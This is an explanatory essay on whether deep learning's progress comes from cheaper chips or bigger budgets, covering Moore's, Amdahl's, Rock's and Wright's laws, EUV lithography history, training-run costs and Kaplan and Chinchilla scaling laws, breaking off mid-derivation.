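# Spending and progress in deep learning compared with Moore's law, and the rising cost of frontier training runs

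## What are Moore's law, a training run and a frontier model?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, while the cost of each transistor falls. Transistors are the microscopic switches that do a chip's work, and for decades this trend gave computer buyers more computing power for the same money. Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which developers train large networks of simple computing units on examples instead of writing rules by hand. Chatbots, image generators and most other recent AI systems use it. Deep learning has also improved fast, but partly because developers have paid for larger and larger computations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed expert review, the computing power, data and labour needed to develop a leading system from scratch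 now cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Forecasters have reason to care whether progress comes from cheaper chips or from growing budgets. The first kind can continue for as long as chips get cheaper, whoever buys them, but the second slows once budgets stop growing. Deep learning has had both kinds at once, and separating them takes a few definitions and one simple equation.

### What Moore wrote in 1965 and 1975

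In 1965 Gordon Moore was director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components (transistors, resistors, diodes) a maker should put on one chip to minimize the cost of each. A small piece of silicon and its package cost about the same however many components they carry, so at first each added component lowers the cost per component. But the more components a chip has, the more likely it is that one is faulty and the maker has to throw the chip away. The cost per component is lowest at the point where adding more would waste more money than it saves.

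In 1965 that number was about 50. Moore estimated that it had been doubling every year and expected this to continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 components by 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970. According to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's page on the law's origins, Moore drew the trend line through only five data points, from 1959 to 1964.

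The trend held anyway. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then a co-founder of Intel, broke the growth into its causes to see whether it could continue. Sixteen annual doublings since the first planar transistor of 1959 had multiplied the number of components on a chip by about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, and finer lines, which let makers pack components more tightly, accounted for about 32. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer circuits and devices, which wasted less of the surface on wiring and insulation.

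Cleverness had contributed the most, but Moore saw room for only perhaps another factor of four from it. The trends in chip size and line width looked likely to continue for some years. He therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade, and this became the standard figure. Intel's *Press Kit* on the law describes the transistor count as doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". If a chip with twice the transistors costs hardly more, each transistor costs about half as much.

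People now often use *Moore's law* more loosely, to mean that computers keep getting faster and cheaper. One common simplification, mentioned in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), is that computing performance doubles every two years. Another version says eighteen months, which according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says AI is progressing faster than Moore's Law* comes from a separate prediction about chip performance by Moore's Intel colleague David House.

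The strict and loose senses are connected because smaller parts can run faster on the same power per unit of area, as Moore pointed out in 1965. But a transistor count measures neither speed nor price. Buyers care about price-performance, the amount of computing a dollar buys, which can lag behind the transistor count. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) cited estimates that the arithmetic available for a dollar had doubled about every 2.3 years since the 1940s, but only every three to five years in the decade before the paper.

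### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a very long series of arithmetic operations. Its units are arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight. During training, the network receives an example and produces an answer. An algorithm then measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly so that the error would be a little smaller next time. This process repeats for billions or trillions of examples.

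Developers train language models in stages. The first and usually the largest is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but isn't tailored to a particular task.

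*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, roughly describes what a network learns as it gets better at guessing the next letter, with the error measured in bits per character. A model that guesses at random has an error of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common lowers this to about 5, and learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4, though the output is still gibberish. Learning which words tend to appear together brings it below 3. At around 2 bits sentences begin to make sense, and further gains are harder. Getting "he" and "she" right throughout lowers the error by less than 0.02 bits, because the mistake is rare and only a letter long. People's error is about 0.7 bits. To close the remaining gap, a model must learn most of what one would want from it, including keeping track of who is dead and knowing that ice cream in a freezer does not melt.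 The early gains take almost no computing, but the later ones take a great deal, so they depend on the training budget.

Post-training follows pre-training and makes the base model useful. Developers train the model further on selected examples, or reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program confirms are correct, as in mathematics and coding. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to plan a trip for a user. A developer pays for training once per model but for inference with every question. The distinction between training and inference matters more than it used to because "reasoning" models work through a problem in many written steps before they answer, which takes more computing at inference. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and this extra computing, whereas earlier ones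 came largely from bigger pre-training runs.

A frontier model is one of the most capable or most compute-intensive models at the time of its release. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, was a frontier model that year but would be a modest model now. The final training run produces the released model, but developers also use computing power for experiments and for runs that they abandon.

### Why researchers count in FLOP

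Nearly all the work in a training run is multiplying and adding numbers. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one multiplication or addition of numbers with a decimal point, and "compute" is the number of FLOP a task takes. A bigger network needs more operations for each example, and more examples mean more passes through the network, so compute depends on both the size of the model and the amount of data.

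The count is also the same on any machine. Lohn and Musser put the training of GPT-3 at 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, or about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. (With a capital S at the end, FLOPS means operations per second. A petaFLOPS-day is the work of a computer that performs a thousand trillion operations a second for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.) A standard laptop would have needed several thousand years to train GPT-3, the hundredth-fastest supercomputer of 2021 two and a half years, and the fastest a little over a week. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 1,600 times the figure for GPT-3.

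A weakness of this unit is that operations can differ in precision. Chips can do arithmetic faster when each number has fewer digits, and deep learning tolerates this well, up to a point. Some of the improvement in AI chips has come from lowering precision rather than from doing more operations at the same precision.

### The budget and the price

The amount of compute in a training run is the product of two things:

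compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

This is true by definition, just as distance is speed multiplied by time. For example, at the prices Lohn and Musser used for Google's AI chips, one petaFLOPS-day cost about $450, or roughly 1.9 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. GPT-3's compute would then have cost about $1.65 million. But they assumed that the chips ran at full speed without a pause, which chips never do, and they thought an outside estimate of $4.6 million was more likely to be right. The second factor therefore has to be the FLOP a developer actually gets per dollar, given the price it pays and the time its chips sit idle.

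FLOP per dollar rises over time as chip makers bring out better chips, partly because of Moore's law. An ordinary customer can do little to speed this up, but can raise its budget immediately. Suppose a developer in 2021 wanted twice the compute of GPT-3. It could pay $3.3 million instead of $1.65 million, or keep to the old budget and wait for price-performance to double. That would take two years if price-performance kept pace with Moore's law, and three to five years at the slower rate that Lohn and Musser cited.

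Growth in the two factors multiplies. If a developer triples the budget in a year in which a dollar comes to buy 1.4 times as much, compute grows 4.2-fold. Researchers state such growth sometimes as a factor per year and sometimes as a doubling time, and it helps to be able to convert. Call the yearly factor g and the doubling time in years T. After T years the quantity has grown by g multiplied by itself T times, and this must equal 2:

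g^T = 2, so T = ln 2 / ln g

As of November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* shows the training compute of frontier language models growing fivefold a year. A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year doubles every T = ln 2 / ln g years. For g = 5, T is 0.693 / 1.609 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. Rearranging the formula gives g = 2^(1/T), so Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, is growth by a factor of 1.41 a year. Over ten years, growth at the Moore's law rate multiplies a quantity by 32, and fivefold annual growth multiplies it by nearly ten million.

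The 5 measures growth in the total compute of a training run, including growth from larger budgets, while the 1.41 measures growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The gap between them therefore does not show that AI chips have outpaced Moore's law. A fair comparison has to remove the effect of the budget first.

### Two versions of the claim

The contrast between deep learning and Moore's law has a strong version and a weak one. The strong version is that spending produces progress in deep learning but did not under Moore's law. The weak version is that spending produces progress faster in deep learning than it did under Moore's law, and that the progress goes to whoever spends the money.

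Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came close to the first half of the strong form in his blog post *Three Observations* (2025), where he wrote that it appears "you can spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains". But he opens the same paragraph by saying that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which makes the gains less impressive. Each equal gain requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. If one step takes ten times the original spending, the next takes a hundred times.

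The historical evidence for the strong form is mixed. According to Gwern, results like GPT-3's took more compute and data than anyone would risk buying, until a few believers obtained a few million dollars' worth. But the same essay also describes AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network from which people usually date the deep-learning boom. A graduate student trained it on two graphics cards with a list price of $500 each. This was the older kind of progress, which came from waiting until chips were cheap enough for a student to try it rather than from outspending others.

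Money has always bought computing power. A bank in 1975 with ten times the budget could have bought ten times as many computers, but it could not have bought the chips of 1985, and the extra computers would not have made its payroll program ten times better. Deep learning may be different because developers can use extra compute to train a single, more capable model.

The weak form is consistent with most of this and is about timing and ownership. Someone who pays for a larger training run gets a model this year that others could afford only later, and owns that model, whereas anyone can buy a better generation of chips.

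The second half of the strong form is the idea that money could not hurry Moore's law. That was true for an ordinary buyer of chips, but the same can't be said of the industry's own spending on research and factories. Moore wrote in 1965 that makers could raise the share of working chips "as high as is economically justified" with engineering effort and no fundamental research, but they still needed money to pay for the engineering.

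## Could more money have made Moore's law run faster?

The chip industry could probably have progressed somewhat faster by spending more, and it did spend more and more to maintain its pace. But that spending took years or decades to have an effect, and people who bought computers had almost no influence over it.

### Why each generation of chips took years

Chip makers advance in generations called process nodes, each a new way of manufacturing that fits smaller parts onto the silicon. The central step is lithography. VerWey (2024) explains in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* that the maker shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals, and repeats this dozens of times. Finer patterns eventually need light of a shorter wavelength, which in turn needs new optics, masks, chemicals and measuring instruments. A factory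 can't make money from any of these until they all work together, exposing hundreds of wafers an hour with little downtime for years, so extra money for the masks doesn't help if the light source is too weak.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which chipmakers now use for the most advanced chips, took nearly four decades to develop. An EUV machine produces light by firing lasers at 50,000 tiny drops of tin a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off nearly flawless mirrors. American researchers began trying to form images with such light in 1981, for microscopes and telescopes. In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita, of the Japanese company NTT, presented initial results aimed at making chips, and by his account the audience did not believe them. The same year AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed similar work to the US government. The reviewers answered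 that silicon chips would never need features as small as 0.1 micron (a ten-thousandth of a millimetre).

By the mid-1990s the chip industry knew it would need a new kind of lithography. Chip makers and their suppliers planned together using a shared forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. According to VerWey, the roadmap called for the new lithography to be in mass production by 2005 if the industry was to keep up with Moore's law. Such plans helped make the law come true. EmbeddedRelated, an engineering website, describes the pace as a sort of self-fulfilling prophecy, because so many companies had adapted to it. A chip maker that fell behind could lose customers for years, according to ICLE (2026), a law-and-economics research centre. But it was also hard for a chip maker to move faster than the roadmap on its own, because it would have needed tools and materials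 that its suppliers planned to deliver later.

EUV missed the 2005 date by fourteen years. ASML, the Dutch company that now makes all EUV machines, shipped prototypes in 2006, and a research centre in New York State used one to make the first test chips in 2008. The first pre-production machine followed in 2010 and the first production system in 2013. Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, did not ship products that relied on EUV until 2019.

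A lack of money nearly ended EUV development. In 1997 the US Department of Energy stopped funding its national EUV programme, and Intel formed a consortium with other companies, called EUV LLC, which committed $250 million to the government laboratories. Andy Grove, Intel's chief executive, pounded the table in anger at the proposal, according to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*, but Gordon Moore saw no alternative. *EUV LLC*, a history of the consortium, concludes that without it American research would have stopped in about 1997 and EUV would not have become an option for chip makers.

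It is less clear that plenty of money could have sped up the development of EUV. VerWey quotes a description of Intel's commitment as "what felt like infinite money for solving an impossible problem". The consortium planned to have a factory-ready machine in 2004, but it closed that year having delivered only a first prototype. Light sources were still too weak and wore out too soon, and makers could not get defect-free masks. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* puts the company's own research spending at more than €6 billion over 17 years.

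Some of the delay was due to a lack of money. Chip sales fell by 32% after the dot-com crash of 2001, which cut research budgets, and by 2012 ASML was short of cash just as customers were testing its first machines. A richer industry might have saved a few years, but it might also have spent the extra money on the wrong technology. In 1997 a task force of SEMATECH, an American industry consortium, ranked EUV fourth among the candidates for the next kind of lithography, behind three that never reached mass production. Canon and Nikon, the leading lithography companies of the time, each backed one of those three.

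Moore's law continued in the meantime because engineers found ways to extend what the older deep-ultraviolet machines could do, but each chip took more work. ASML estimates that a chip of the 7-nanometre generation takes 34 lithography steps with the older machines and nine with EUV. In this case, spending more money kept progress on schedule while EUV was late.

### What ten times the budget bought

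A customer with ten times the budget could buy ten computers instead of one, but ten computers rarely do one job ten times as fast. Some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so the computers can share only part of the work.

Gene Amdahl, an IBM computer designer, made this argument in 1967. If a fraction s of the work has to run in sequence and N processors share the rest evenly, then

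speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

This is now called Amdahl's law. Suppose a payroll job takes ten hours on one computer, and four of those hours are sequential work. Ten computers cut the other six hours to 36 minutes, so the whole job takes 4.6 hours and runs 2.2 times as fast. Adding more computers can never bring it below four hours. A single computer ten times as fast would finish in one hour, because it speeds up the sequential part as well.

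| Share of work that is sequential | Speed-up with 10 processors | With 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The 40% figure is realistic for the time. Amdahl, in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, estimated that for ten years data-management "housekeeping" had made up about 40% of executed instructions, and that this work was mostly sequential. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve the share but was unlikely to cut it to a third, so the speed-up could not exceed five to seven times. The alternative was to wait for a faster processor. *Moore's Law*, a set of lecture notes from UMSL, puts the wait for one ten times as fast at six to eight years.

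In the same 1967 paper, however, Amdahl cited a study of computer prices by Kenneth Knight of Stanford, which found that performance at any given level of technology rose with the square of cost, a pattern known as Grosch's law. A customer who paid twice as much for one larger computer could expect four times the performance. By contrast, Amdahl estimated that putting two processors side by side took 2.2 times the hardware and gave 1.8 times the performance. So in the 1960s customers could get much more speed by spending more, until they had the largest computer on the market. After that, they could only wait for a faster one or try to make many processors work together.

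Scientists who needed the fastest machines did the latter. At Sandia National Laboratories, Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported three physics programs that ran more than a thousand times as fast on 1,024 processors as on one. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of their work was sequential, so Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of only about 110 to 200. The difference is that Amdahl's formula assumes a job of fixed size. Gustafson observed that scientists with a bigger machine almost always set it a bigger problem, for instance a simulation with a finer grid. The part of the work that processors can share grows with the problem, while start-up and other sequential steps stay about the same. If s′ is the sequential share of the running time on the parallel machine, the speed-up becomes

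scaled speed-up = N − (N − 1) × s′

With ten processors and a sequential share of 1%, this gives a speedup of 9.91. A bigger budget then makes it possible to solve a bigger problem in the same time, but not to solve the old problem in a thousandth of the time. Payroll doesn't benefit much, because a bank has only so many employees to pay. Weather forecasting does, and so does training a neural network, because the work divides well over many chips.

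Supercomputers therefore improved faster than Moore's law for a time. The TOP500 list has ranked the world's 500 fastest since 1993, using a test that solves a large system of equations and lets the problem grow to fill the machine's memory. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, found that performance on the list grew 1.91-fold a year until 2008. Their figure for Moore's law was 1.59-fold, based on the looser version with a doubling every eighteen months. To find the cause, they counted the processors in each new system built from ordinary processors. That number was growing 1.29-fold a year, more than enough to explain the gap. After 2008 it grew only 1.07-fold a year, and growth in performance fell to 1.55-fold, slightly below their figure for Moore's law. Over eleven years, performance would grow about a thousandfold at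 the earlier rate but only about a hundredfold at the later one.

Strohmaier and colleagues counted processors, not dollars, so their figures show only roughly how much of the growth came from buyers spending more. Supercomputers improved through better chips and through more chips per machine, and when the number of chips per machine nearly stopped growing, they improved at about the pace of the chips alone. The fastest supercomputer, LineShine in Shenzhen, has 13.8 million processor cores on about 45,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Yet the November 2026 Top500 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest since the list began. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) quotes the list's organisers as saying that growth has moved to the data centres that AI companies build.

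### Eighteen times the research for the same doubling

Unlike the chip buyers discussed above, chip designers spent money directly on progress, and they needed to spend more as time went on. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The method, which Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) set out in the working-paper version, starts from a simple identity:

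growth rate = research productivity × research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" bases its growth rate on the two-year doubling of the transistor count (35% a year with continuous compounding, or 1.41-fold a year) and treats it as constant from 1971 to 2014. It measures research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then dividing the total by the average income of college-educated men. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, even though some of it went on equipment. This number rose 18-fold. Since the growth rate did not change, research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level, or by 6.8% a year.

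The 18-fold estimate depends on which spending counts. Intel does research on many things besides transistors, and semiconductors made up 75% of its patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010. When the economists counted each firm's research in proportion to the share of its patents that were for semiconductors, research effort rose 8-fold, while a broader measure showed a 26-fold rise. Intel's own effort rose 347-fold, but this mostly reflects the company's growth, since it accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that missing some early research would make their estimate too high, so they included firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild.

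Another objection is to using steady exponential growth as the yardstick. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the paper, points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since 1970, and argues that it is unsurprising that going from 32 million to 64 million takes many more researchers than going from one to two. This is a fair criticism of the phrase "harder to find", because that standard is demanding. But the industry still had to raise its research effort many times over to keep Moore's law on schedule.

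If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level while research productivity fell as it did, density would have been doubling every 36 years by 2014 instead of every two. That estimate is too pessimistic, because with less research the easier ideas would have lasted longer. Productivity probably fell partly because the industry did so much research and used those ideas up, as Bloom and colleagues suggest.

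The effect of more money is harder to estimate from these data. Taken literally, the identity implies that doubling the effort in a given year would have doubled the growth rate, so that density doubled every year. Bloom and colleagues accept that researchers may duplicate each other's work, especially if their number jumps suddenly. In one check they assumed that growth rises with effort to the power of three quarters, in which case doubling the effort would have made density double every 1.2 years. But the identity ignores the lag between effort and results, which the history of EUV suggests is long. Companies also used Moore's law as a target for their research programmes. If they spent only about what they needed to hit it, the record can't show how much faster progress would have been with a much larger budget.

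### What factories cost

Chipmakers had to pay for factories as well as research. Moore described a second law, which he attributed to Arthur Rock, a member of Intel's board. Rock's law is that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, according to Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors, Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025).

It has held up fairly well. SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, puts the cost of a factory at about $4 million around 1970 and $10–20 billion or more today. That is a doubling about every four and a half years, or every six years or so after inflation. The consultancy IBS estimates the cost of a large factory of the 2-nanometre generation at $28 billion, $8 billion more than for the previous generation, according to TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*.

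Lithography machines have also become more expensive. In 2001 ASML and Nikon quoted $15–20 million for a future EUV machine, according to VerWey. The first that ASML shipped for pre-production use, in 2010, cost $120 million, and by 2023 the price had reportedly reached $350 million. ICLE puts the newest type, which prints finer patterns, at more than $400 million.

Transistors could still get cheaper because their number grew faster than the cost of the factory. Over four years Moore's law multiplies the transistors on a chip by four, while Rock's law doubles the cost of the factory. If the factory makes as many chips as before, each transistor carries half the factory cost. But this margin has gone at the leading edge. IBS expected 2-nanometre chips to cost about 50% more than those of the previous generation, so each would need at least 50% more transistors just to keep the cost per transistor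 level. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, finds that the cost per transistor had been nearly flat for years and is now rising at TSMC's newest generations, although the engineering has kept to its rhythm. (A dollar can still buy more computing from a better-designed chip, so the price-performance of AI chips is a separate matter.)

A company can afford such factories only if it sells enormous numbers of chips, and few do. Conversable Economist reports that TSMC typically spends 30–50% of its revenue on factories and equipment. SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries* counted four companies planning to make leading-edge chips, including Rapidus, a start-up backed by the Japanese government. It warned that rising costs could force Samsung or Intel to drop out. ASML is already the only company left in EUV lithography, since Canon gave up on it by 2009 and Nikon in 2011.

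### Does progress follow the calendar or the number of chips made?

Customers may have affected the pace of Moore's law by buying chips. In 1936 Theodore Wright, writing about aircraft, proposed what is now called Wright's law: the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage every time the total number ever made doubles. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. If Wright's law holds for transistors, Moore's law is a by-product of rising production, and larger orders would have sped it up. Larger orders would have made no difference if cost falls with time alone.

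The two ideas look different on paper. Let t be time in years and x the total number of units made so far. A generalised Moore's law has cost falling exponentially with time, and Wright's law has it falling as a power of x:

Moore: cost = B × e^(−mt)

Wright: cost = C × x^(−w)

The constants B, C, m and w differ between products. If output also grows exponentially, so that x = A × e^(gt), then t = ln(x/A) / g. Substituting this into Moore's formula gives cost as a constant times x^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with w = m/g. The economist Devendra Sahal noticed in 1979 that when output grows exponentially, any product that obeys one law also obeys the other.

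For example, suppose that the cost of a transistor halves every two years and the total number ever made doubles every year. Then w is 0.5, and each doubling of the total goes with a 29% fall in cost. The logarithm of cost would form a straight line against either the date or the logarithm of the total. The two laws would make different predictions only if the total's growth rate changed. If the total began to quadruple every year, Wright's law would predict that the cost halves every year, while Moore's law would still predict that it halves every two.

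Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested the rival formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. For each one, they fitted the formulas to the data up to some past date and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was close behind. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between formulas. The two laws performed similarly because output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured values of w clustered tightly around m/g, as Sahal's argument predicts.

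So the study can't settle whether buying more chips makes progress faster. Nagy and colleagues say they would need enough cases where output did not grow exponentially to tell the laws apart, and their database had none. They also tested a formula by the economist William Nordhaus that combines time and cumulative output, but although it fitted past data well, it forecast so badly that they dropped it. They lean towards Wright's law for long periods, because other work had found information technology improving faster than exponentially. Even clear evidence for Wright's law would not show whether higher output lowers prices, since people buy more of a product when it becomes cheaper.

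Even if Wright's law is right and larger orders do bring costs down, a single customer gains little from placing one. With w at 0.5, an order large enough to increase the total number of transistors ever made by 1% would lower the cost per transistor by about half a percent. Every other buyer would get the same reduction, including competitors who had paid nothing extra.

### Who paid and who benefited

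Money therefore bought progress under Moore's law, as it does in deep learning. The chip industry needed rising budgets for research and factories to keep up its pace. The two cases still differ in who pays, how soon the money takes effect and who gets the result.

Chipmakers funded Moore's law mostly from chip sales, so their customers shared the cost. Intel approved its first $200 million for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in 1992, and the first products came 27 years later. An AI developer pays for its own training run and has a model within weeks or months. Its spending doesn't replace the chip industry's, because the run needs chips that the industry spent decades learning to make.

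Intel's experience also shows how hard it was for a company to keep the gains to itself. When ASML ran short of money in 2012, its three most important customers agreed to fund further work on EUV in return for shares. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC $1 billion each, according to VerWey. But Samsung and TSMC shipped the first products made with the machines. Their customers, such as phone makers, then got better chips without funding the research.

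Not everyone shared in this progress. The Dutch government bars Chinese firms from buying EUV machines, and companies that can't afford one have to make less advanced chips. Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, cites the research firm TrendForce on an acute shortage of factory capacity for 3-nanometre chips. TSMC dominates that capacity, and AMD, Apple, Broadcom and Nvidia are now all trying to secure it. A company with a large budget can get more of the current generation of chips while others wait, but it still can't make the next generation arrive much sooner.

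## What does extra spending buy in deep learning?

A developer that can't yet get next year's chips can rent more of the current ones and use them all to train one model. The extra money pays for more computation, which lets the developer train a larger model on more text. The model then predicts text with less error and usually does better on useful tasks. The gain is predictable but shrinks quickly, because ten times the compute removes only about a third of the error that training can still remove. Developers now also pay for reinforcement learning after pre-training and for more computation each time a model answers, both of which have diminishing returns too.

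### From dollars to arithmetic

Epoch AI uses a few typical figures to estimate the cost of training runs. An Nvidia H800, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for AI work, can do at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. Renting one costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. During pre-training it averages 15–35% of its top speed, partly because it often has to wait for data. At $2 an hour and 25% of top speed, the sum is

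9.89 × 10^14 × 3,600 × 0.25 / $2 ≈ 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar

The least favourable figures in those ranges give 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar and the most favourable 8.3 × 10^17.

At the middle rate, a million dollars buys 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly one and a half times the compute used to train GPT-3. That is 500,000 chip-hours, or 57 years on a single chip. To finish training in weeks, the developer has to spread the work over thousands of chips.

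### How thousands of chips train one model

In data parallelism, every chip holds a copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch, the set of examples used for each adjustment of the model's weights. The chips then average their proposed adjustments, so all the copies stay identical. This doesn't work if the model is too big for one chip. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, but an H800 chip holds only 80. Tensor parallelism solves this by splitting the large multiplications inside each layer among several chips. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few of the layers, and each chip passes its results to the next. Developers of large models usually combine all three methods.

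Batch size limits how far data parallelism can go. A larger batch lets more copies of the model work at once, but beyond a certain size the extra examples add little information about how to adjust the weights. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put this critical size at 1–2 million tokens (words or parts of words) for the largest models they could train. They used passages of 1,024 tokens, so a batch of 2 million tokens holds about 2,000 passages. If each copy needs at least one passage, only about 2,000 copies can usefully work at once. By their fit, the critical size grows by about 65% when the loss (prediction error) falls by 10%.

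Communication between chips is the other limit. Data-parallel copies have to exchange their adjustments after every batch. Tensor parallelism requires an exchange within every layer, so developers mostly confine it to small groups of chips with very fast links. In a pipeline, the later chips stand idle until the first results reach them. If a pipeline has p stages and the batch passes through in m pieces, the idle share of the time is

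(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With eight stages and eight pieces, chips are idle 47% of the time. With 64 pieces, they are idle 10% of the time, but more pieces require a larger batch, so the limit on batch size applies again.

The adjustments must happen one after another, which limits how much extra processors can speed up training (Amdahl's law). Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the optimal number of adjustments rises only as compute to the power of 0.03, so a run with a billion times the compute would need less than twice as many. Later results favour training on more data, which suggests this figure is too low, but training can still be split among processors far more effectively than a bank's payroll processing can.

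*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) compares several image classifiers, including AlexNet, which trained on two GPUs for five to six days in 2012, and NoisyStudent, which trained on about 1,000 of Google's AI chips for six days in 2019. The number of chips rose about 500-fold, while the training time hardly changed. In 2025 xAI used 200,000 GPUs for Grok 4, as the philosopher Toby Ord noted in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025).

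### A larger model and more data

A developer can spend extra compute on a larger model, on more data or on both. The compute of a run is approximately

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Kaplan and colleagues derived the 6 by counting operations. To process one token, the model multiplies by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2 operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many, or 4 more. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the figure of 3.1 × 10^23 from Lohn and Musser. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many now do, N counts only those.

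Researchers measure the result as loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and a loss of zero would mean the model gave every correct token a probability of 100%.

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss falls as a power law when model size, data and compute grow together, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. When compute C was used optimally, loss was proportional to C^(−0.05), so ten times the compute lowered it by about 11%. They advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, the model would be 5.5 times as large and train on 1.8 times as much data. Developers took a similar approach, training models with 175 to 530 billion parameters on roughly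 300 billion tokens each.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that such models were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. From more than 400 training runs, they concluded that model size and data should each grow about 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold. They attributed much of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule, which makes adjustments to the model smaller as training nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, so short runs performed worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length. This distorted the estimated value of data.

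Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice by training a model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests because its compute was divided better between model size and training data. It was also cheaper to run.

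### The return on ten times the compute

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. These two terms make up the reducible loss, which more compute can remove.

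The coefficients in the 2022 paper were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the results of 240 runs from a chart, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the formula again. The original coefficients implied that a model needs about 70 tokens per parameter, but the new fit gave 20, which matched Chinchilla's own training and was close to the results of the paper's other two methods. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the error came from a setting that made the fitting software stop too early. The paper's main advice still held, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) upheld it again after checking how the original method responds to various changes.

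| | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

These numbers show how much extra compute buys. For a given C, the product of N and D is fixed at C/6, so a larger model means less data. The loss is lowest when moving a little compute from one to the other no longer helps, which happens when aA/N^a = bB/D^b. The two penalties then stay in a fixed proportion as the budget grows, and both shrink at the same rate:

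reducible loss ∝ C^(−ab/(a + b))

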